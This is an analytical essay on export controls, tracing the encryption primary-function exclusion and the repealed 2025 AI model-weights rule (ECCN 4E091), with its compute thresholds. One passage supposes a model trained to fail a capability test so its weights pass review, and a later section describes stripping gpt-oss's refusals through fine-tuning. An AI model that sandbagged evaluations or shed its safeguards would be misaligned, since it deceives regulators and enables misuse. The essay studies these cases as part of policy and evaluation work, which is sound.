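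### The exclusion and its tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a first step in October 2008, when it created a class of products with "ancillary cryptography". The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Amends Encryption Export Rules* described this as cryptography "not primarily useful for computers, communications, networking or information security". Because the government had decided that it did not need to examine these products' encryption, BIS's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) exempted them from review and sales reports, but they still belonged to the encryption category.

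Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2009 to take such products out of the category altogether, and the United States did so on June 25, 2010, by adding Note 4. *Identifying Encryption Items* reproduces the text. A product that used cryptography left the category if it met all of these conditions:

- Its primary function or set of functions is not information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information.
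- Its cryptography does nothing except support that primary function or set of functions.
- The maker will give the authorities, on request, the details they need to check the other conditions.

Computing included operating systems and computer parts. Sending or storing information did not disqualify a product from the exclusion if it supported entertainment, mass commercial broadcasts, copy protection or the management of medical records.

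The June 2010 rule defined the primary function as the "obvious, or main, purpose of the item", and as the function that does not exist to support other functions. Its examples of excluded products included printers, household appliances, robots, fire alarms, cars, inventory software, weather monitors and drafting programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that the encryption in such products did not raise national security concerns. Other controls could still apply, so a camera maker had to check the sensor category. A refrigerator fits no other entry, so it was classified as EAR99. According to BIS's *Encryption rule summary*, exporters could classify these products themselves or request a formal classification.

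The exclusion carried little risk because of its second condition. A refrigerator that encrypts only its own fault reports is of almost no use to a buyer who wants to hide a conversation. If the maker added a general messaging service, the encryption would no longer just support refrigeration.

The exclusion also covers only the product as a whole. The encryption components, source code and technology used to make it may still be controlled. Canada applies the same Wassenaar text, and Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* gives the example of an airplane with an encrypted communications device. The airplane normally qualifies because its purpose is transport, but an exporter shipping a spare part that uses encryption must assess that part separately.

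### The 2016 rewrite

Note 4 listed what the encryption category did not cover. In December 2016, Wassenaar's members deleted the note and wrote its tests into the control entry itself. The United States followed in August 2017 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017). Among products whose encryption exceeds the key-length threshold, entry 5A002.a now covers:

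- a.1: items that have information security as a primary function;
- a.2: digital communication or networking systems;
- a.3: computers, and other items that have information storage or processing as a primary function;
- a.4: other items whose encryption supports a secondary function, if a built-in device or program performs it and would come under the encryption controls when sold alone.

In *BIS Implements Wassenaar's Note 4 Amendment* (Export Law Blog, 2017), the export lawyer Clif Burns compared the old and new texts. Burns traced a.4 to Note 4's second condition, which "never seemed to apply to much of anything", and suggested that a.4 might cover the shoe phone from the television comedy *Get Smart*. BIS gives the example of an exercise bike with a web browser. Secure browsing is a secondary function of the bike, but the browser is a mass-market program, so the bike stays outside the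 entry.

The exceptions for entertainment, broadcasting, copy protection and medical records moved into the definition of the cryptography that the entry covers. BIS said in the 2017 rule that the scope stayed the same except for some newly excluded encryption that supports secondary functions, but said in later guidance that the scope of Note 4 did not change. Under either description, the rewrite did not bring new products under control.

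The entry's new wording matters for AI because it refers to "a primary function", which implies that a product can have several primary functions and that one sensitive one is enough to bring it under control.

### A printer, a game and a messaging app

An office printer might encrypt documents on their way from employees' computers. It receives information and stores it briefly, but only to print, so it falls outside the entry. The printer could come under a.4 if the maker built in an encrypted fax machine, unless the fax component qualified for release by itself. BIS treats fax as communication, and the fax machine's encryption would not support printing.

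An online game that encrypts traffic between thousands of players is exempt because its encryption supports entertainment, even though the game does much of what a communications network does. Global Affairs Canada applies the exemption even to equipment for large gaming networks, provided that the manufacturer specially designed the equipment for gaming. A general-purpose server would not qualify merely because a game company had bought it.

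A messaging app might use the same algorithm and key length as the printer and the game, but it falls under the entry because people use it to communicate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* contrasts a chat app with one that lets a car repair shop's customers exchange secure messages with their mechanic. Although the two apps could share most of their code, the repair app is outside the entry because it provides communication only in the context of vehicle repair.

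The same guidance page draws similar distinctions between other products:

| Inside the entry | Outside the entry |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose laptop | Child's laptop that connects only to one literacy site |
| Wi-Fi chip for a cell phone | Chip that connects a utility meter only to specific meter readers |
| Chat app | App for discussing repairs with a local car shop |

In each row, the design of the excluded product limits what a buyer can do with it. An army could run its communications on ordinary laptops but would get little use from one that can connect only to a single reading site. BIS can therefore check a product's stated purpose against its design.

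### Purpose instead of sales

The mass-market conditions concern whether the public can buy a product at retail, whether buyers can install it themselves and whether they can change its encryption. The primary-function test concerns the product's purpose, however it is sold. A factory robot built to one customer's specification and installed by the manufacturer's engineers would fail the mass-market conditions, but it could leave the encryption category because its purpose is manufacturing. A messaging app with a hundred million users still falls under the entry unless it meets the Cryptography Note.

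BIS's outline for exporters puts the primary-function test before the mass-market test. The first test excludes the robot, so it has no encryption classification, while mass-market treatment only moves the messaging app to another encryption entry. The app also keeps that treatment only while it remains on public sale, whereas limiting who may buy the robot would not change its purpose.

A rule that classified AI models by purpose would likewise treat weights the same whether they were on a public website or a private server. That would remove the incentive to publish a model to escape control, but the rule would work only if a regulator could identify what a model is for.

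### Narrow models

The primary function of some models is easy to identify. A model that only designs proteins might take a description of a desired molecule and return a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It cannot write a letter or break into a computer. A regulator could confirm its function from its inputs, outputs and training data, much as BIS can see that a meter chip connects only to meter readers.

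But an identifiable function can still be dangerous. A protein-design model might help one user design an enzyme for laundry detergent and another design a toxin. The encryption entry lists functions connected with secrecy, computing and communication, so an AI rule would need its own list. Including protein design would bring the detergent company's model under control, while leaving it out could exempt a model that is good at designing toxins.

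A model for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, has an equally clear function. BIS counts penetration testing as information security, so an encryption product built for it cannot use the exclusion. The June 2010 rule also required a license to sell encryption products with "penetration capabilities" to governments outside the allied group, if buyers could use them to attack or disrupt networks. Under a similar AI rule, a penetration-testing model would stay subject to export controls even if nearly all its customers were defending their own systems.

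### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model translates documents, writes code, explains chemistry and drafts letters, and none of these functions exists merely to support another. A developer who describes the model's primary function as producing text is being no more informative than someone who says that a laptop runs programs. BIS keeps general-purpose laptops under the entry because people can use them for many things.

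The second condition of Note 4 would be harder still to meet. An engineer can confine a refrigerator's encryption to fault reports, but a model's dangerous and useful abilities depend on the same weights. Finding a mistake in a payment system takes much the same skill whether the model is helping a programmer or a thief. Even if the developer tells the model to refuse thieves, the developer cannot show that the skill serves only programmers.

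The encryption precedent gives little support for exempting general-purpose models on the grounds that most of their uses are harmless. Most uses of computers and telephones are harmless too, but the primary-function exclusion has never covered them. Generality can even be a reason for regulation, as in the European Union's duties for general-purpose models.

American industry objected to this limit from the start. TechAmerica, a trade group representing 1,500 technology companies, told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in August 2010 that the idea behind Note 4 was very useful but its value to computing and communications companies was "highly limited". Its letter, in the BIS *Record of Public Comments*, proposed controlling only items whose primary function was information security. TechAmerica argued that computers and networks increasingly needed encryption to protect personal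 data, so the encryption category would absorb much of the computing and telecommunications categories. It also complained that some products fell outside both exclusions. A smartphone's operating system, for example, was too general for Note 4 and might not qualify as mass-market because it was not sold separately at retail.

TechAmerica had a good point about the category's breadth, since adding standard encryption to an ordinary processor could change its classification even if buyers wanted it for the same work as before. But someone with secrets to protect would also most want general-purpose computers and communications products. The 2016 rewrite kept both under the entry. Their makers got relief mainly through mass-market treatment and License Exception ENC, which came with conditions on sales, customers or reporting. Those provisions are a better precedent for a developer who wants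 lighter treatment of a general-purpose model.

### Three rules for one coding model

Suppose a company trains a model to write and repair software. Testers then discover that it is also very good at finding flaws an attacker could exploit, the kind of ability that prompted the June 2026 order. To classify the model by its primary function, a government could rely on the company's stated purpose, on what most customers do with the model, or on its performance at a listed dangerous task.

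#### Declared purpose

Under the first rule, the company would state that the model is for software development, and the government would release it from control unless the documentation or marketing pointed to a sensitive purpose. The company could classify the model before launch at almost no cost, just as a printer maker can.

The rule works for printers because a printer's design limits how its maker can describe it. A company that called its chat app a vehicle repair aid would have trouble explaining why the app let strangers discuss anything they liked. The coding model's design would not limit its maker in the same way. A company that wanted to sell an attack tool could train a model on software flaws, call it a code-quality assistant and truthfully say that programmers use it to check their work.

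The rule would also treat honest developers worse than those who disclose less. If one company warned customers that its model could find exploitable flaws and offered it to security teams, the warning and the offer would be evidence of a sensitive purpose. A competitor with an equally capable model could avoid control by saying nothing. A government could punish false statements, but it would be hard to prove that a stated purpose of "software development" was false.

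A developer might instead put the model inside a narrow product, such as an app that answers only questions about accounting software. The restriction could have some value if the weights stayed on the developer's servers, but if the app came with the weights, a buyer could extract them and use the model for something else. The encryption rules treat the airplane and its spare part as separate items. A regulator could similarly release the accounting app and still classify the weights inside it separately.

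#### Dominant actual use

The second rule would rely on evidence of what customers do instead of the company's description. Suppose the model receives a million requests a day and 0.5 percent of them are attempts to find flaws in other people's systems without permission. The government would release the model from control because its dominant use is plainly ordinary programming, even though there would be 5,000 of those attempts a day.

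Growth could make the figures look better while the problem got worse:

| | Total requests per day | Attempted attacks per day | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Second year | 10,000,000 | 15,000 | 0.15% |

Attempted attacks have tripled, but their share has fallen by 70 percent. A company could lower the share deliberately by adding a free autocomplete feature that generates millions of harmless requests. Counting attacks instead would prevent this, but the rule would then no longer depend on the model's primary function.

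Even an honest company would struggle to count how often its model is used for attacks. A request to check code for mistakes looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or from someone who has stolen it. An attacker can also divide a job into small requests that each resemble routine programming. Developers of open-weight models have no records of use once people run the models on their own machines. Before any model is released, there is no customer use for the government to examine.

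The rule would overreach with specialized defensive models. A small model that hospitals use only to find flaws in their own systems would be controlled because flaw-finding is its dominant use, even if it were much weaker than the coding model. Its status could also change if a different group of customers began using it, even with the same weights. The encryption exclusion avoids this problem because it depends on what a product is designed to do, so a game still counts as a game even if two players use it to exchange secret messages.

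#### Ability on a listed dangerous task

The third rule would classify a model by what it can do, regardless of its label or customers. The government would list dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software, and control any model that performed one of them above a set level. The coding model would therefore be controlled. The June 2010 rule's paragraph on penetration capabilities was similar. It described what buyers could do with a tool, and it applied alongside the primary-function test.

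A developer could evade the rule by training the model to fail the test, then releasing weights from which users could recover the ability. A worst-case review could catch this, but the government would still have to decide how many attempts to allow. If the model succeeds in 2 percent of independent attempts at a task, its chance of at least one success depends heavily on the number of attempts:

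- one attempt: 2 percent
- 100 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent

An attacker who can recognize a working exploit needs only one success, so a test that allows a single attempt would greatly understate the danger. Better software around the model, such as a program that runs the code the model writes and returns the errors, could raise the success rate further without changing the weights. The list would also need constant revision, because a model that is harmless on every listed task could still be dangerous on one that officials had not thought of.

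The rule could overreach because a model that understands large programs well enough to repair them will usually be able to find their flaws. As coding models improve, more of them would cross a fixed threshold, and the rule could cover ordinary programming tools, much as TechAmerica feared the encryption category would cover ordinary computers. Testing whether a model can complete an attack, rather than only find a flaw, would keep some of these tools outside the rule, but not the most capable ones, which defenders would most like to have.

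This third rule is the hardest of the three to evade, but it classifies models by capability rather than purpose. A model's purpose could still reduce the testing it needs. A weather model that accepts only atmospheric measurements and returns only forecasts has no plausible way to attack a network, so a regulator could exempt it after checking its design. Biologists would test protein-design models, and security specialists would test intrusion-testing models. General-purpose models would need every test on the list.

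## The 2025 US rule that exempted weights by what was already published

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule used training computation to decide which AI models were powerful enough to control, but exempted models whose weights were already public and closed models that it treated as weaker than the best public one. Most of the rule concerned exports of AI chips. The part on weights was mainly one new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, which is the closest the United States has come to classifying weights by availability.

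### What the entry controlled

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights ("parameters") of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations ("operations"). The total included calculations for the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those for collecting and preparing the training data.

The entry included a worked formula for a simple network with N weights and D training examples:

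- running one example forward through the network: 2N operations
- working backward through it to correct the weights: 4N operations
- training on all the examples: 6 × N × D operations

For a language model, each token counts roughly as one example. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used about 2.3 × 10²², roughly 1/4,400 of the threshold.

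This count would be easy to evade through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to imitate its abilities. A developer could train a large closed model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then use its answers to train a second model with another 2 × 10²⁵, and neither run would reach 10²⁶. A technical note therefore added the runs together if more than 10 percent of the second model's training used unpublished data from the first. The operations used to generate that data also counted, so the second model's total would exceed 1.1 × 10²⁶ and it would be controlled.

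But if the first model's weights were public, its training did not count, and the second model's total would be only 2 × 10²⁵ plus the operations used to generate the data. The developer could also avoid the addition by publishing the data.

The license requirement applied worldwide. BIS would presume approval for 18 listed foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and presume denial for the rest. A license exception let companies based in the United States or the listed destinations hold controlled weights in most of the world if they met security requirements. The entry also covered closed models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US controls. It restricted where copies of the weights could go, but not access through an API.

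### The floating threshold

Two notes to the entry removed some models from control. Under the first, 4E091 did not cover weights that were "published" under the general definition in section 734.7. This exemption applied however much compute was used in training, so a model trained with 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the threshold, would have needed no license under 4E091 once its weights were published.

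The second note also exempted some closed models. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. The most advanced model was judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Commentators often oversimplify the note as exempting any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one.

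A closed model trained from scratch came under control only if its training operations reached both 10²⁶ and the number from the second note. At first, the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ probably decided every case, since BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more operations than that. If someone later published a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the limit for closed models would rise to that number without a new regulation.

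This is a floating threshold, a control limit that rises automatically as more powerful items become publicly available. It didn't matter who published the model or where, so a Chinese company could have raised the limit for American exporters, as could an American company that wanted its own closed models exempted.

The second note thus let a developer's competitors benefit from its release. The January 2000 encryption rule had done much the same for products functionally equivalent to a retail product, but the note measured equivalence by the number of operations used in training.

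An exporter could classify its own model by relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. It could also ask BIS to classify the model. The note did not specify the benchmarks or how to combine them.

### Models derived from published weights

A company may train an open-weight model further and choose not to publish the result. The new model's training operations include those used to train the original. Without a separate allowance, a hospital that fine-tuned a large open model on its own records could have ended up with controlled weights.

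The first note therefore exempted derived models unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of X, whichever was higher. The rule's introductory explanation gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself uses 2.5 × 10²⁵. The regulation's figure also fits the rest of the entry better, because it equals 25 percent of X when X is 10²⁶, the point at which the floating threshold begins to rise.

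A derived model that exceeded the allowance was not automatically controlled. If a company added 4 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵, the new model would lose the special exemption, but its total of 7 × 10²⁵ would still fall below the main threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose the most advanced published model used 4 × 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it with the most efficient published methods. X is then also 4 × 10²⁶. A derived model may add at most a quarter of that, or 10²⁶ operations.

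| Model | Training operations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model A | 9 × 10²⁵ | Free, because it is below the fixed threshold |
| Closed model B | 3 × 10²⁶ | Free, because it is below X |
| Closed model C | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled |
| Private model derived from the published one | 4 × 10²⁶, plus 8 × 10²⁵ | Free, because the addition is below 10²⁶ |
| Private model derived from the published one | 4 × 10²⁶, plus 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled |

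Before the 4 × 10²⁶ model was published, closed model B would have needed a license. It is now exempt because another company decided to publish that model, although B's own weights and abilities haven't changed. The first derived model is also exempt, even though its total of 4.8 × 10²⁶ is higher than closed model C's. The rule treated it more leniently because so much of its training had gone into the published model.

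The results change if the published model's developer used unusually poor or good methods. Suppose the developer wasted so much computation that a competitor could match the model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, using publicly documented methods. X would be 1.5 × 10²⁶, and closed model B would remain subject to export controls even though it used less computation than the published model. The allowance for derived models would fall to 3.75 × 10²⁵.

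If the developer instead used secret techniques that halved the computation needed, others would need 8 × 10²⁶ operations to match the result with published methods. That figure would then be X, and closed model C would also be exempt. This version makes sense if the question is what outsiders could do for themselves, since they can download the model but not the techniques. But it requires someone to estimate X for a training run that nobody has carried out.

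Finally, the note provided that X should not fall when training methods improved. If X was 4 × 10²⁶ and a new paper showed how to match the published model with half the compute, X would stay at 4 × 10²⁶. BIS wanted exporters to have certainty. Without this provision, a company could lawfully send weights to a foreign data center in March and need a license to send the same file in June because a university had published a better algorithm.

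The drawback of that certainty is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model as methods improve. If methods became four times as efficient, a closed model trained with 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations could match one that would once have needed 1.56 × 10²⁷. It would still be exempt, despite being far more capable than the published model that had set the limit.

### The earlier limits on computer speed

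Export officials had already spent years adjusting a limit on computing power. In the 1990s they measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a license to send computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or faster than 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, in a group of countries that included China and Russia.

Ordinary computers soon reached the limits. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to come under the restrictions for some countries, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. President Clinton raised the limits several times and in January 2001 announced a single limit of 85,000 MTOPS. A year later President George W. Bush announced an increase to 190,000, which was 95 times the limit for military buyers six years earlier.

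BIS later replaced the unit. The 2025 rule reprints a control on technology for building digital computers that run faster than 24 "weighted teraflops", a measure of trillions of calculations per second adjusted for the type of processor.

Each increase in the computer limits required a government decision, so the limits could lag behind the market. A floating threshold avoids that delay, but it rises without officials first deciding whether they still want to release the more powerful items. Clinton and Bush could have refused an increase even if faster computers were widely sold, whereas under 4E091 officials would have had to amend the rule to stop the limit from rising.

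A single published model can also supply everyone who has the hardware to run it, whereas one fast computer on sale abroad does little for a country that needs a thousand. This is why the formal test for foreign availability considers quantity. It is therefore more reasonable for one model to change the limit than for one computer, but the limit can also change suddenly.

### BIS's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled weights because a thief or an unreliable customer could copy them instantly, remove the model's safeguards more easily and use the model indefinitely. It therefore considered even one diversion of a powerful model an extreme risk.

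BIS set the fixed threshold partly by availability. Weights of models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered such models, so BIS concluded that controlling them would be ineffective. The argument resembles a finding of foreign availability, but BIS made it in the rule's explanation without following the formal procedure for such a finding. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with around 10²⁶ operations, to significantly lower the barriers to activities that threatened national security.

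BIS concluded that the benefits of publishing model weights outweighed the risks "for now", drawing on a July 2024 report from another part of the Commerce Department. Small research groups could study the models' safety, and small companies could build products outside leading developers' expertise, such as translation tools for particular languages. BIS also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, because the open models' developers had used less computation and lacked some proprietary techniques.

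BIS exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open model. Anyone who wanted to misuse AI could download the open model, so BIS thought they would have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one. BIS had reasoned in much the same way in 2011, when it exempted mass-market encryption software that anyone could already download.

BIS chose training computation as its measure because researchers had found that, for a given model design, more computation generally produces better performance. It is also practical for companies, which set a computing budget before training and so know in advance whether a model will need a license. A capability test cannot be run until the model exists. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

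### Weak points in the reasoning

The "no incentive" argument works only if models can be ranked on a single scale. The coding model from the previous section might score worse than the best open model on an aggregate of benchmarks that included history and translation, yet be much better at finding exploitable software flaws. A hostile intelligence service would then have good reason to steal it. If the company had trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations when X was 4 × 10²⁶, the rule would have exempted it without anyone testing what it could do to a network.

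The rule's explanation also described the exemption differently from the note that put it into effect. According to the explanation, the exemption was for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. But the note compared training operations, and BIS had observed that proprietary techniques let closed developers train more capable models with the same computation. Suppose a developer's secret methods are three times as efficient as the best published ones. If it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, others would need 9 × 10²⁶ to match it. With X at 4 × 10²⁶, the model would be exempt even though it was considerably more powerful than any public model.

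BIS could have corrected this by converting each closed model's operations into the number that published methods would require. But developers would then have had to disclose how efficient their secret methods were, and the government would have had to verify those disclosures.

The unlimited exemption for published weights was also hard to reconcile with its justification. BIS defended it on the grounds that, as of January 2025, no known open model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the best closed models were ahead of the open ones. If either fact changed, the exemption would continue until BIS amended the rule. BIS promised to monitor the risks of open models in the meantime.

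A defender could reply that the exemption only followed the general treatment of published technology, and that a rule against publishing weights would raise free-speech questions like those in the encryption cases. That is a good reason to exempt published weights, but it does not explain why one developer's publication should also exempt a competitor's closed model. The second note is justified only if controlling the closed model has become futile, which depends on how closely the two models match.

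Other critics thought the whole rule too strict. Morrison Foerster recalls that industry and US partners and allies protested its effects. Their objections are weak evidence of opposition to 4E091 in particular, because the rule also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and those limits affected far more companies than a control on the weights of a few closed models.

### Claude models below 10²⁶

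A December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic bears directly on the choice of yardstick. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). The post also cites a clarification from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

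On those figures, 4E091 would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic could have stored their weights in foreign data centers without getting a license under the entry or meeting the security conditions of its exception. BIS had expected models to become seriously dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic built frontier models with fewer.

The threshold might still have covered some important models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. The government singled out those two model families in June 2026. The rule could also have produced higher totals, because it sometimes added the compute used to train a closed model that had generated data for another model.

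According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, McCandlish wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run. McCandlish reasoned that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI took on more algorithm research, even if training runs did not grow much. Relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

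A fixed training threshold can become too loose as training methods improve, because dangerous models drop below it. If methods become three times as efficient, a developer can match an old 10²⁶-operation run with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ then permits models that would previously have needed 3 × 10²⁶. Computer speed limits instead became too strict as hardware improved, because they began to cover ordinary machines.

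Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers, down from the 10²⁶ it called a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. A company's support for a rule is somewhat more credible when the rule would burden the company rather than its rivals, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's comparison while other developers keep their figures secret.

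Lowering the fixed number would have had less effect under 4E091 than under an ordinary threshold, because the limit was the larger of the fixed number and X. If the fixed number were 10²⁵ and X were 8 × 10²⁵, closed models would still be uncontrolled up to 8 × 10²⁵. A government that wanted to control more closed models would also have to change how X was set.

The floating part could also have failed to rise when it should have. It depended on how many operations someone would need to match the best open model. If an open-weight developer improved its models through better published algorithms rather than larger training runs, X might never have risen above 10²⁶. A closed model just over 10²⁶ would then have remained subject to export controls even if an open model outperformed it. Its exporter would have been in much the same position as the American software companies that needed a license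 to export encryption that foreigners could already get.

Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use it to set common limits on development. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms as well as in computation, so a developer that trained an equally good model with fewer operations would get the same score. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in the abilities that export officials care about. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

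The number of training operations is still somewhat useful as a first filter, because a company can count them without running a dangerous test and can't lower the count by teaching the model to fail. But the Claude figures are a strong argument against relying on a low count alone.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

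The announcement did not repeal 4E091, which remained in the regulations. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, apparently to rescind parts of the framework, and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the announcement's planned repeal was not yet a final action that Congress could review, but that its instruction not to enforce the rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency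 regulations.

BIS formally repealed the 2025 rule through an interim final rule that it filed on November 16, 2026, and that took effect three days later. The interim rule removed 4E091 and, according to Morrison Foerster, several license exceptions. It kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made advanced chips and a license exception for chip manufacturing.

ECCN 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months without BIS enforcing it. There is no record of how officials would have calculated X in a disputed case, or of what they would have done when a newly published model raised the limit for everyone else.

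## Measuring whether a model's capability is already available

A rule that exempts a model because an equivalent is already available requires someone to establish that the equivalent exists. Officials regulating encryption could at least compare key lengths. Under the 2025 rule on model weights, officials never had to make such a finding, so the best examples of these comparisons come from developers deciding whether to publish their weights and from government laboratories testing Chinese models.

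The US approach goes back to July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now and to keep collecting evidence.

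The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on that advice when it exempted published weights in 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the NTIA's report. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and assigned the evaluation of American and foreign models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. CAISI now gathers some of the evidence the NTIA wanted. The White House's voluntary review of closed models for cyber risk still leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

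### Making the comparison

A regulator could look for an equivalent in four steps:

1. Choose the models that count as already available.
2. Test them and the new model on each dangerous ability of concern.
3. Give every model the fine-tuning, tools and computing budget that a serious attacker would give it.
4. Decide, before seeing the results, how small a difference counts as equivalent.

The comparison set should include the strongest public model for each dangerous ability, which may not be the strongest model overall. For example, a small model trained on biology papers could be the right comparison for a biology test but useless for the others.

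Models are harder to compare than encryption keys because they differ in many abilities at once. Suppose an open and a closed model are equally good overall, and each is equally likely to lead on any of ten unrelated tests. The chance that the open model leads on all ten is 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰). Real abilities tend to improve together, so the true chance is higher, but a regulator who required a match on every ability would rarely find one. The regulator would have to choose the few abilities that matter, so an availability rule needs much the same list of dangerous tasks as a capability rule.

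The testers' budget can matter more than the choice of model. The Decoder describes a study of 291 tasks that measured how long a hacking task, in hours of human work, a model could complete. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. The study also found that this task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress:

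- increase from the larger budget: 10.5 ÷ 3.1, or about 3.4 times
- doublings: log₂ 3.4, or about 1.76
- equivalent progress: 1.76 × 5.7 months, or about 10 months

In the last step, a small test can make different models look the same. Suppose a closed model succeeds on 55 percent of tasks and an open one on 45 percent. If each attempts 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so the ten-point lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks each, the error falls to about 2 points, and the lead is clear. A rule that treated "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence would therefore reward developers for running small tests. The regulator should set a margin, such as five points, and require enough testing to rule out a larger lead.

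### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Only the second question concerns availability, since the first would matter even if there were no other open models.

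In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss by imagining an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do substantial further training but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for answering dangerous requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability.

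The team then trained the model to use a web browser on biology problems and trained it on 264 cybersecurity "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. For comparison, they tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High.

The biology results show why the testers had to modify the model. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests.

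The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, though some differences were within the margin of error. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It had a statistically significant lead on one of OpenAI's own tests, in which models had to find mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures.

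Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity skills. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker might manage that many while searching public code for flaws, but that many attempts on a live network would probably be noticed.

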